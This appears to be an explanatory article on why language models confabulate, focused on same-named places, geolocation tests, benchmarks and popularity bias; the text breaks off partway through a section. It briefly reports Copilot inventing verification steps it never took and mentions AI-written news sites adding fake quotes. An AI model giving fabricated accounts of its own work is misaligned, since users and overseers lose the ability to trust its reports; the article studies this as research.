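# Confabulation in model reasoning: same-named places and how chains of hypotheses drift from the evidence

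## What confabulation means, and how one photograph was traced to the wrong city

A language model confabulates when it gives a fluent, specific answer, or a reason for one, that neither its evidence nor its knowledge supports. The term does not imply intent to deceive. Models readily confabulate about places because many places share a name and because a photograph or short text often fits several towns. A model may confuse a town with another of the same name, or choose a town that nothing in the evidence points to and then argue for it. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers disagree about whether this leads them to catch such mistakes more often than to build on them.

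Alberto Saiz photographed a flood in the streets of Valencia, Spain, for the Associated Press on October 30, 2024. The following year, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University showed the photograph to several chatbots and asked where it came from. Grok, xAI's chatbot, placed it in Venice, Italy. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), the Tow Center's account in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how Grok reached this answer. Someone in the picture wore a shirt with the words "Venice Beach". Grok took the words literally and narrowed its search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy. It chose Italy because the number plate and the buildings suggested Europe.

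Only the move from shirt to location lacks support. People wear souvenir shirts a long way from the place printed on them, and a "Venice Beach" shirt is about as likely to turn up in Valencia as in Venice. Probability theory puts the point exactly. A piece of evidence changes the odds between two candidates by the ratio of how likely it is under each:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | Valencia) / P(evidence | Venice)

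That ratio is close to one for the shirt, so the shirt should not have changed the estimate, but it is far above one for a Spanish number plate.

The model used the clues only to choose between Venice, Italy, and Venice, California, although a close look at the plate counted against both. Within that choice, its reasoning was sensible. The European clues ruled out California, and the water fitted the Italian Venice, which floods.

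Perplexity Pro Search, another chatbot, identified the same photograph correctly. It started with the license plate, whose format suggested a car registered in Spain, then considered the stucco walls with stone or brick trim and the muddy brown water familiar from pictures of the Valencia disaster. Those clues gave it a place and a date to search for, and further searches led to the photographer. The other chatbot had also used clues to guide a search, but a different clue narrowed it. Still, Perplexity Pro got only this one of the ten test photographs fully right, so its method was hardly reliable.

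The full test covered seven chatbots and ten pictures by photojournalists from major agencies. The Tow Center asked whether each picture was real, and for its location, date and source. A fact-checker could find all of this fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which matches a picture against published ones. An answer passed only if the location, date and photographer were all correct. Of 280 queries, 14 passed, or 5%. GPT-5, new at the time, did best, with just over a quarter. The 5% is a poor guide to how often the chatbots misplaced a photograph, because they did better on location than on date, and worst on photographer.

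The Tow Center also remarked that chatbots often built later steps on an earlier wrong conclusion, and that those that got the location wrong often got the date and photographer wrong too. This observation comes from reading outputs, and the Tow Center gave no count. It fits the Venice case well, but the errors may also occur together because a photograph that is hard to place is hard to date.

These results describe systems from 2025. In October 2026, Postma and Ramalho (*Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*) tested newer models for the investigative group Bellingcat on geolocation, the task of working out where someone took a photograph. They used 52 pictures that had never appeared online and asked only for coordinates. The best models placed more than half of them within 25 kilometres of the true spot, though none came close to finding the exact spot every time. Gross misplacements still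 occur. Starting in February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about circulating claims and logged 39 major errors in five months. One video showed a fire in Glasgow, close to the city's Central Station. Grok took it for footage of Tel Aviv under Iranian missile fire, and ChatGPT matched it to a blaze in a named Tel Aviv street, giving a date and citing an Israeli news outlet. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to posts instead of the video files. Both objections concern how often ordinary users encounter such errors, which a count of errors alone cannot show.

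### How a guess turns into context

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

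P(x₁, …, xₙ | input) = P(x₁ | input) × P(x₂ | input, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | input, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here the input is the user's question and any attachments, and each x is a token. From the second factor on, each token's probability also depends on the tokens the model has already generated.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. One component converts each image into a series of numerical vectors, which enter the model alongside the text. A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Users can ask for one in the prompt. Reasoning models are models that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that score well), to write a long chain of thought before answering.

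The model generates a chain of hypotheses the same way it generates any other text, with each sentence becoming input for the next. Once it states that the flood happened in a place called Venice, it builds on that statement. Chat systems mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, but within the model's turn, only the wording can distinguish a sentence read off the picture from one guessed from a shirt. A "perhaps" helps only if later sentences keep the same uncertainty. Text that has just placed a flood in Venice most naturally continues with the dates of Venetian floods. The photograph is still in the input, so the model can later return to the number plate and withdraw its claim about Venice.

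Search can widen the gap between a picture and the text about it. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center test appeared to describe a picture in words and then search for that description. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high mistook a house in Morocco wrecked by the September 2023 earthquake for one in Ukraine hit by Russian shelling. The phrase "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both houses. Drift is this growing gap between the claims in a chain of hypotheses and what the original evidence supports.

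The chain is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what determined the answer. When asked about a photograph of the earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft's Copilot wrote that it had extracted camera metadata from the file, run the picture through three search engines and checked US copyright records. It concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the photograph at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The file was a screenshot and contained no camera metadata. The claim that the shirt misled Grok is therefore a plausible interpretation of what Grok wrote, and only an experiment that changed the shirt could confirm it.

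### Confabulation, hallucination, error and deception

The word "confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story, and was a clinical term before it was used in computing. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old man with a severe memory disorder that followed heavy drinking. About ten weeks into a stay in a central London hospital, he told his doctors that he had been there two days and that he was on the coast of Essex. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) discusses another patient, Henry, who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for 30 years. Asked how he could then have four children, he said they were adopted, which was also false. Clinicians call the first claim primary confabulation and the second, which defends it, secondary confabulation. When a language model makes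 further false claims that keep its answer consistent with an earlier one, researchers call it snowballing. The behaviour is similar, but the mechanisms are fundamentally different, as *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation by its lack of grounding rather than its falsehood, since someone without the relevant evidence can still be right by accident. A chatbot that guessed Valencia from the colour of the shirt would have confabulated, even though the answer was correct. If it had relied on a misprinted caption instead, it would have made an error without confabulating. De Boer and colleagues likewise treat a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data as misinformed rather than confabulating.

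Confabulation is one kind of hallucination, the wider term for any generated content that lacks support. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, questioned the older metaphor of hallucination early on. De Boer and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that a hallucination is a false perception and a text model perceives nothing. Usage remains loose. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

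Two technical definitions of confabulation are nearly opposite, though Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib answers correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The paper's detector, semantic entropy, measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that persist through every rewording and every change of sampling settings, with no expression of doubt. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion.

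| Answers when someone repeats or rewords the question | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Always wrong, in different ways | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Always wrong, in the same way | A different kind of error | Confabulation |

Grok's single answer of "Venice" could belong in any row. The broad sense of confabulation, an answer without support, covers all three rows unless the model had learned a falsehood. This sense is the useful one for a reader who has only one answer and one chain of reasoning to judge.

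Deception is harder to separate from confabulation, because some researchers define it by its effect. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, count any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs as deceptive. They class hallucination as "behavioral" deception, a side effect of training. They call deception "strategic" only when there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects the output on that basis. The Tow Center wrote that chatbots had "blatantly lied" about the steps they took. Copilot certainly invented searches, but the test provides no evidence about whether it had a goal in doing so. A system rewarded in training for plausible explanations could produce the same report.

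### Premises, inferences and reuse

A wrong answer alone does not show what to fix. The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three faults that need different repairs. An unsupported premise is a claim that enters the chain without evidence, and repairing it means going back to the source. An invalid inference is a bad step from claims that may be sound, such as reading a plate correctly as Spanish and concluding that the car is in Lisbon because Lisbon is in Spain. The repair is to correct the step. Reuse occurs when later steps depend on an earlier error, so correcting only the original error leaves everything derived from it uncorrected. In one of the survey's examples, a chain gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29, when it is 1, and carries the wrong number into later products. An error that appears in the chain but is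 not used in later steps does not count as reuse.

In the Valencia case, the unsupported premise is that the photograph comes from somewhere called Venice. The elimination of California reuses that premise, and so would any search for the date of a Venetian flood. Depending on how one divides the chain into steps, the error can also be described as an invalid inference from a true premise, that the shirt reads "Venice Beach". Either way, the repair is to drop Venice as a constraint and list the candidates again. Yu and colleagues had a similar difficulty when two members of their laboratory independently labelled 48 chains. The two agreed less on unsupported premises (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.65) than on reuse (0.86).

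A bad premise can also arise without any misleading clue. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center test recognised the Vatican in a picture of Pope Leo XIV but named one of his predecessors, often Francis, and so arrived at the wrong date and photographer. The Tow Center guesses that they did this because pictures online show the earlier popes far more often.

The effect of more reasoning on such errors is less obvious than the Venice case suggests. *The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compared one small model with its reasoning switched on and off, across 200 answers to trivia questions. Without reasoning, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning, it attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated on 66%. Accuracy rose, but the model stopped abstaining (declining to answer or giving a coarser answer).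 The Tow Center similarly found that "Deep Research" or extended thinking in larger systems produced more answers but not necessarily more correct ones.

Researchers offer four views of what causes the error and how reasoning affects it. One is popularity bias, in which the model chooses the best-known candidate over a less-known correct one. Another is that each step builds on the one before, so an early error grows as the chain continues. Others disagree and hold that further reasoning corrects more errors than it adds, because a longer chain gives the model more chances to check a candidate against the evidence. A fourth view is that the model settles on an answer first and then produces steps to justify it.

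## How common shared place names are, and how well models tell them apart

In *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (November 2026), Horde-Vo, Duckham and He built a gazetteer, a database of place names with coordinates and administrative units. Of its 51,249 entries, 8,745 (17.1%) shared a name with another entry. In the United States, 1,779 of 3,200 entries (55.6%) shared a name with another American entry. Brazil had more entries, 5,600, but only 9.3% of them shared a name with another Brazilian entry.

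These figures mostly describe administrative units, not towns. The gazetteer stops at roughly county level, so the American figure largely reflects how many states have a Jackson County or a Washington County. The gazetteer leaves out villages, streets and parks, and some of those names repeat far more often. *Toponym resolution leveraging lightweight and open-source large language models and geo-knowledge* (Hu, Kersten and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly 400 places called Victoria Park in OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. One is in London, England, and another is in London, Ontario, so even "Victoria Park, London" does not identify a single park.

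### From a name to a place

Toponym resolution means deciding which real place a name in a text refers to. An invented example of such a text, based on a real news story, is "A former school in Enfield will become apartments for seniors, Greenwich Time reports."

A system starts by finding the names, here "Enfield" and "Greenwich". Only Enfield gives the location of the school. Greenwich is part of a newspaper's title, a use researchers call associative rather than literal. A system that ignores the difference might put the school in Greenwich. The title is still useful because it suggests where the newspaper is based.

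Next, the system lists candidate places. A gazetteer such as GeoNames has entries for Enfield in London, Connecticut, New Hampshire, North Carolina and County Meath, Ireland, among others. A language model without a gazetteer must build this list from what it learned in training, and it may leave out the right place or add one that does not exist.

Then it weighs the candidates against the context. One method is to look for the location that fits the most names. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterTD*, a system for locating photographs of disasters, write this as

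l* = the location l that maximises Σᵢ 1[l ∈ L(Gᵢ)]

where L(Gᵢ) is the set of possible locations for the i-th name, and the term 1[…] equals one if l is in that set and zero if not. The sentence about the school produces a tie. London has both an Enfield and a Greenwich, and so does Connecticut. If the article went on to mention Hartford, Connecticut would lead by three names to two.

A newspaper's location can help show which of several same-named places an article means. Local newspapers often leave out the state because their readers know it. Greenwich Time, for example, is a Connecticut daily, so "Greenwich" in its articles probably means the town in Connecticut. Models do not always use this clue. In an example from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of using ChatGPT to locate local news, ChatGPT placed an article from a Sarasota, Florida, newspaper in Charlotte, North Carolina, instead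 of Charlotte, Florida.

Population is another clue, since writers mention large places more often than small ones. Enfield in London has about eight times as many residents as Enfield in Connecticut, so population alone gives odds of 8 to 1 for London. If a story in a Connecticut newspaper is 200 times as likely to be about the Connecticut town, multiplying the odds, as in the Valencia example, gives 25 to 1 for Connecticut. But a system that mistook Greenwich for the London borough would count the newspaper as a second reason to choose London, so its mistake about Greenwich would support a mistake about Enfield.

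Population alone is an unreliable guide to which place a name refers to. Hu and colleagues tested a rule that always picks the most populous candidate, counting an answer as correct if it fell within 161 kilometres (100 miles) of the true location. The rule was correct for 72% of names in one collection of news articles, but only 22% in a collection of Wikipedia articles chosen for their ambiguous place names. Popularity bias may be a similar weakness in language models.

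Finally, the system chooses a candidate and writes a full reference, such as "Enfield, Hartford County, Connecticut, United States". Software called a geocoder can then turn this reference into coordinates. Hu and colleagues first tried training models to give coordinates directly, but the coordinates were often wrong or changed from one attempt to the next. The models did much better at naming the county, state and country.

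### How often models choose correctly

Hu and colleagues got good results from small models with that design. They fine-tuned (further trained) a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Combined with three geocoders, it placed 91% of 83,365 names within 161 kilometres of their true locations. The best earlier method, a vote among seven systems, reached 84% in their previous work.

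But a score based on distance can hide confabulation. One of Hu and colleagues' models placed Dean Woods Road in Metcalfe County, Kentucky. The road is in Adair County, and Metcalfe has no road of that name. The geocoder still found a point close to the real road, so the invented address would count as a success. Another output, "Kiri Kiri Prison, Auckland, New Zealand", also does not exist. They found that this happened mainly with lesser-known places.

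Welscher, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Ask an LLM?*, therefore tested models without a geocoder. They used the Local-Global Lexicon, a collection of small-newspaper articles that researchers chose because they contain many ambiguous place names. Each model received an article with one place name marked and had to give the country, the state or province, and the county or its equivalent. The test covered 4,381 mentions and nine models with 3 to 42 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and Microsoft Phi families.

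They scored each level separately, using three standard measures:

precision P = correct answers / (correct + wrong answers)

recall R = correct answers / (correct answers + answers left blank)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if a model is usually right when it answers and rarely leaves a blank.

| Level | Best F1 of any model | Average F1 of mid-sized models | F1 of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
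| Country | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| State or province | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| County or equivalent | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Identifying the country is close to solved on this collection, at least for the better models, but identifying the county is still harder. Welscher and colleagues conclude that passing the county a model predicts to a geocoder could do more harm than passing only the state or country.

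The scores may be somewhat too high. Welscher and colleagues counted two names as the same if their spelling was at least 50% similar, so that "Clay County" would match "Clay". Their published examples fit a common formula, in which similarity is twice the number of characters that the names share in order, divided by their combined length. That formula makes "North Carolina" and "South Carolina" 86% similar, so a model that confused the two states would get full credit. They leave testing this threshold to future work.

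Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did best overall. The largest model, Phi-3.5-MoE, with 42 billion, did worst, and Welscher and colleagues do not know why. It may be because Phi-3.5-MoE is a mixture of experts that uses only about 6.6 billion of its parameters for any one token, or because it is older than Phi-4. Either could explain the result even if larger models are not generally worse at this task. Hu and colleagues found a small advantage for size, and their most accurate model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, reached 93%.

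Failures clustered in certain places. On average, the models missed 90% of the mentions located in Gori, a municipality in the country of Georgia, at the county level. They missed 82% of those in Gaza at the state or province level, and more than half of those in Iran and Iraq at the country level. Failures also clustered around several American county names, including Cass, Lancaster and Hartford. Some of these percentages are based on very few mentions, with 25 for Gori and 24 each for Gaza and Iran.

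Welscher and colleagues suggest that the models confused the country of Georgia with the American state. That is plausible, but their scoring rules count only blanks as misses and count wrong names separately. A model might well leave the county blank because it thought Gori was in the American state, or because it knew the right country but not its municipalities. The misses therefore show where models gave no answer, which is a safer failure than naming the wrong place, but not how often they chose a different place with the same name.

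Horde-Vo and colleagues mapped the errors of text encoders, small models that search engines use to match passages by meaning. Even a strong encoder identified the right country less than half the time in parts of the United States. They think repeated European place names are a likely cause, but they did not separate that from other causes.

The Local-Global Lexicon is also a narrow test. About three-quarters of the mentions are of places in North America, and none of the nine models is close to the leading systems of late 2026. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues, 2026) used reports from a wider range of countries. It tested an agent, a language model that can use tools over several steps, which searched GeoNames, reasoned about the results and selected an entry. On 969 place names from 47 reports, 91% of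 the agent's selections were within 161 kilometres of the right place, compared with 83% for an older rule-based system.

The two systems also made different kinds of mistakes. The rule-based system placed "central Mediterranean" in Davao, in the Philippines, perhaps because GeoNames lists "central" as an alternative name for Davao. It took "Dar-fur" for Dar es Salaam in Tanzania. The agent placed the Mediterranean correctly and chose North Darfur for Darfur, which is too narrow but in the right region. The agent's error rate, which here includes names it failed to place, was about 25% in Africa and Asia and 6% in the Americas.

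These scores combine confusion between same-named places with every other kind of error. *Beyond the Surface* comes closer to measuring that confusion alone. ChatGPT placed the same city in different states in 3.10% of cases, and the study describes the problem as rare. Adding facts from a database to the prompt left the figure almost unchanged, at 3.18%. The facts helped with Charlotte but caused problems elsewhere. The lookup always chose the most populous place with a given name, so it supplied Henderson, Nevada, for another Henderson. The 3.10% counts conflicting locations, so it could miss a town that ChatGPT consistently placed in the wrong state.

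### What models know about the places themselves

To choose between two Enfields, a model has to know something about each. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of knowledge, though not with same-named places, in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They count 20 models, but their main table lists 19 and a random-guessing baseline.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark has 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each of three cities, Beijing, London and New York. One question asks which of the options is a point of interest in Beijing: Silver Spoon Cafe, Haidian Library or neither. The library is real, but another language model invented the café. Wang and colleagues checked such inventions against their map data. Other questions ask how places relate to one another, such as which roads intersect, or about attributes such as a road's length.

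The models did poorly. The best model on the Beijing questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.50, while random guessing scored 0.36. Two models did worse than guessing. Scores were generally higher for New York than for Beijing or London, and lower in areas that appear less often in training data. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

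Most models were more likely to reject a real place or relation than to accept an invented one, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is missing knowledge. This conclusion may not hold for open questions. A multiple-choice question gives the model an invented place to consider and the option of rejecting every answer. Someone who asks a chatbot where a photograph was taken usually provides neither, so the model has to come up with a name itself.

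Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors through training. They started from a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model on answers marked as good or bad. For a good answer y to a question x, the method increases the value

σ(β(r − z₀)), where r = log [P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x)]

P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the model gives the answer before and after training. z₀ measures how far the new model has moved from the original in general. σ is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at zero and one, and β sets how quickly it flattens. With a high β, small changes in probability bring most of the benefit, so the model stays closer to the original.

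Standard KTO uses one β for all questions. Wang and colleagues used 0.1 for questions about whether a place exists, 0.3 for relations between places and 0.5 for attributes. This raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, from 0.35 to 0.49 on a version of the benchmark with a "Cannot Determine" option. The new score is 39% better than the original model's and 30% better than the best result with a single β.

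The model still got about half the questions wrong. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also fell from 69 to 64, while standard KTO left it almost unchanged. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved only from 0.18 to 0.24. No one has shown that this training helps a model choose between places with the same name.

### Enfield, Connecticut, in the London news

The sentence about the school comes from a real mix-up. In November 2026, Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism, reported on 15 local news websites that appeared to be written by AI. One of them, London News North, had published a story about a school in Enfield becoming apartments for seniors. The story seemed to come from Greenwich Time and was about Enfield, Connecticut. A sister site, Manchester Mirror, ran a story about an investment in a veterinary laboratory in Bolton, Massachusetts, as news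 from Bolton in Greater Manchester.

Press Gazette found six such stories. Tribune Cambridge covered a Canadian folk singer's new release within two hours of the original story in a Cambridge, Ontario, newspaper. Oxford Daily reported the death of a doctor from Barton, Connecticut, apparently because Oxford has an area called Barton.

The other two errors involved place names inside the names of organisations, rather than towns of the same name. Standard Liverpool wrote about a permit for a mill in Utah because the mill's owner was called Anfield Energy, and Anfield is a part of Liverpool. Oxford Daily ran a story about graduates of Barton Community College. Both mistakes came at the start of the procedure, where a system should separate such names from the location of the event.

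The sites' owner, Times Intelligence Media Group, says in its terms that professional editors or journalists approve all material. It did not respond to Press Gazette. James Cracknell, who edits several local newspapers in north London, said anyone who checked the Enfield story should have seen that it was about Connecticut. He also said London News North had earlier reworked stories from those newspapers and added fake names and quotes.

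These cases show that published news stories can confuse same-named places even when the original article contains enough information to tell them apart. Five of the six stories linked to or cited a source. The six errors can't be used to calculate an error rate, because Press Gazette didn't report how many stories with ambiguous place names the sites published or how many of those they placed correctly. It may also have missed other errors. The sites would also be an unusual sample, since they cover places in Britain, and many British place names recur in North America.

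It is not certain that a language model confused the towns. Press Gazette ran the stories through an AI detector it had helped develop, which rated all of them as mainly AI-written. This is evidence that AI wrote the text, but it doesn't show how the story was selected. A simple program could have searched the web for "Enfield" and passed every result to a model with instructions to write it up as north London news. The model would then not have had to choose between the two Enfields, because its instructions had already placed the school in London.

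## The view that the best-known candidate displaces the right one

Popularity bias is the simplest explanation for why a model picks the wrong place when several share a name. On this view, the error happens at recall. The name "Paris" brings up Paris, France, before the model starts reasoning, and any other Paris comes up too weakly to compete, or not at all. The chain of thought then starts from the wrong city. Its steps may be sensible, as Grok's were when it preferred Venice in Italy to Venice in California, but they build on that mistake. If this is right, more reasoning will do little good, and the fix has to come earlier, when the model recalls candidates.

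### How fame and clues combine

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, write the idea as

pᵢ ∝ πᵢ × φᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to candidate i. The prior πᵢ is larger for better-known candidates, and φᵢ is the belief that the evidence alone would support. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the products still have to be scaled to add up to one.

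Suppose an article mentions Paris, and that the prior favours the French capital over Paris, Texas, by 200 to 1. The other clues in the article favour Texas by 20 to 1. (Both numbers are invented.) Then

odds of France over Texas = 200 × 1/20 = 10

The clues point clearly to Texas, but France is still 10 times as likely. A second, independent set of clues of the same strength would make Texas twice as likely as France.

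Choosing the best-known place can be rational. If 200 of every 201 such articles mean the French city, a model that always answers "France" will be wrong about only one of them. That error will look like popularity bias to anyone who sees only that article. A wrong answer that names a famous place is therefore weak evidence of bias.

The prior becomes a bias when it doesn't fit the material. For example, a newspaper in north-east Texas mentions the local Paris far more often than the web does. Always choosing the most populous candidate failed on ambiguous names in the same way. The model is also biased if it gives the clues too little weight, or if it states "France" without qualification when there is a 9% chance of Texas.

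Models seem to take their priors from their training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgments of how popular something is follow its frequency in that text more closely than its popularity on Wikipedia. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) examined pairs of facts that share most of their wording, where one is more common in training. The hallucination rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the two facts' popularity, so each tenfold increase in the ratio raised the rate by the same amount. Places with the same name closely resemble these pairs, since "Paris" is the shared wording and "Texas" the small part that differs.

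### One name, two meanings

An earlier paper, *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024), tested names that really are ambiguous. Each of its 49 names, including Jaguar, Apple and Amazon, can mean a company or something else. Eight were also place names, including Cisco, a town in Texas. The researchers first confirmed that each of six models could describe both meanings, then asked each model to group the names by what they had in common, which showed the meaning it preferred. For the place names, all six preferred the company.

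Finally, they asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a founding year or an area. They counted an answer as correct if the model chose the right meaning, even if it got the fact wrong.

| Wording of the question | Right meaning is the preferred one | Right meaning is the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Name only ("Apple") | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| Name and type ("company Apple") | 99.0% | 85.1% |

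The second row is more surprising because the models missed the less preferred meaning about 15% of the time even though the question stated it outright. When asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing is a corporation.

Many of these errors correlated with popularity. The companies Amazon and Nike have far more Wikipedia views than the other companies that share a name with a mythological figure, and no model treated either name as mythological when given only the name. For Disney and Tesla, where the person is more popular than the company, models tended to get the person right. The correlation is based on a small set of names, and none of the models is newer than 2024. It also concerns companies and towns, which are easier to tell apart than two towns.

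### Famous wrong options

Abdallah and colleagues built the PopMCQ benchmark to vary popularity directly. It turns 12,210 questions from four datasets into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers to each question, and Wikipedia page views determined how popular each one was. Each question appeared in six versions, with the same right answer in all but the last, where it was "None of the above". The results below are averages over 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

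| Version | Wrong options | Correct | Chose one of the two most popular options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Random | 42.5% | 46.4% |
| Popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | 53.6% |
| Gradient | High, medium and low popularity, all above the right answer | 42.4% | 49.4% |
| Direct contest | One very popular, two of medium popularity | 40.1% | 48.6% |
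| Reverse control | All less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | 55.9% |
| None of the above | One very popular, two obscure | 14.5% | 56.3% |

In the popular trap, models chose popular but wrong answers 53.6% of the time on average. The headline figure of 66% comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one dataset. The bigger problem for the view is that making every wrong option more famous than the right one did not make the models less accurate. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous options are sometimes easier to rule out because they have little to do with the question.

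Supporters of this view point to which errors the models made. In the popular trap, where the right answer is always the least popular option, correct answers and popular choices had a correlation of −0.88. Much of that correlation follows from the design, because any error there is a choice of something more popular, whatever caused it.

A fairer test is how the errors divide among the three wrong options. If fame had no effect, two-thirds of the errors would fall on the two most famous. The averages imply a share of about 95%, which suggests that fame has a strong effect. However, on the largest dataset the share is close to 96% for nearly every model, including some that barely beat guessing. This uniformity is odd, and may come partly from how the popularity ranks were computed.

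Abdallah and colleagues next tested whether the models lacked the facts. Five models answered, without seeing any options, questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. Each model then received the popular-trap version of the questions it had answered correctly. The models got only 52% of these right. This is good evidence that a model can have the knowledge to answer a question and still choose a wrong option. It doesn't show that fame was the reason, because there is no matching score for the same questions with obscure wrong options. About 75% of the errors on these questions went to the two most famous options, not far above the two-thirds expected if fame had no effect.

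In the reverse control, 29% of the errors from the popular trap disappeared. Since average accuracy was almost the same in both versions, about as many answers must have changed from right to wrong. The control is also weaker than it looks, because questions without enough obscure options used the baseline version instead.

The last version may show the effect of fame most clearly. Models chose the famous option 34% of the time and "None of the above" 11% of the time, leaving about 27% for each of the two obscure options. Fame affected the models' choices, but less than their tendency to pick one of the names rather than reject them all.

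Larger proprietary models did lose accuracy in the trap. On MuSiQue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% in the baseline to 58.7%, and scored 67.3% in the reverse control. The reasoning model o1-mini fell from 70.1% to 64.5%. Popularity bias would produce this pattern, but the figures cannot all be right. Claude is also listed as choosing one of the two most popular options 50.5% of the time in the trap. The right answer is never one of those two, so Claude's 58.7% and 50.5% should total at most 100%, but they add up to 109.2%.

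Abdallah and colleagues also report that chain-of-thought prompting hardly helped, which would support the idea that reasoning only carries the error forward. Their prompt asks the model to think through each option but ends with "Answer:", and their standard scoring reads the next token. If they scored this test the same way, they read the answer before the model could write any reasoning.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, separated fame from other causes more carefully. They asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer or which of two cities has more people, and also asked for the numbers themselves. The models' choices often contradicted their own numbers. To measure the effect of fame, the researchers built a set of questions in which the more popular item was the right answer exactly half the time, regardless of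 word order, word associations and whether the model's numbers were right. Models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the more popular item was the right answer. The order of the two items in the question mattered more. The larger models relied on shortcuts mainly when their numbers were unreliable, which may be reasonable.

All of these tests are only proxies for confusion between places with the same name. PopMCQ lists different names as the options in each question, so it tests choice rather than recall. The strongest form of the view is that a model may never recall the right Paris, and a multiple-choice question can't test this because it lists the right answer.

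### Dividing fame back out

If fame multiplies the probability of a candidate, dividing by it should recover the belief that comes from the evidence. PopDebias, the correction that Abdallah and colleagues propose, approximates this without retraining the model. It gives each option a weight

wᵢ = 1 − b × popularityᵢ / (highest popularity among the options)

and multiplies the model's probability for the option by that weight. The strength b is an estimate of how much more popular the model's choice is than the right answer. A small regression predicts it from features such as the model's confidence and the spread of popularity among the options. The method then rescales the results and moves them somewhat towards equal probabilities, which lowers the model's confidence.

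In the Paris example, France leads by 10 to 1. If the popularity ratio is 200 to 1, Texas keeps almost all of its probability, and France falls behind once b is slightly above 0.9. When b is 0.5, France still leads by about 5 to 1.

PopDebias raised average accuracy in the popular trap from 43.8% to 75.8%. Most of that gain probably comes from the test's design. Falcon-7B rose from 26.5%, close to guessing, to 76.2%, though reweighting can't supply facts that a model lacks. Because the right answer in the trap is always the least popular, a rule that picked the most obscure option without reading the question would score 100%. When the wrong options were random, the gain was about 7 points. Even that may overstate the improvement, since the right answers in these datasets tend to be obscure.

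The method also needs a list of candidates, a popularity score for each, the model's probabilities, and some questions with known answers for calibration. A gazetteer could supply the list for places that share a name. But most mentions of Paris refer to the one in France, and a correction tuned on exceptions would get some of those mentions wrong.

### A signal for familiar names

Research on models' internal activity suggests how a famous name could mislead a model before any reasoning starts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity at each token into a few recognisable components. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got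 them all wrong.

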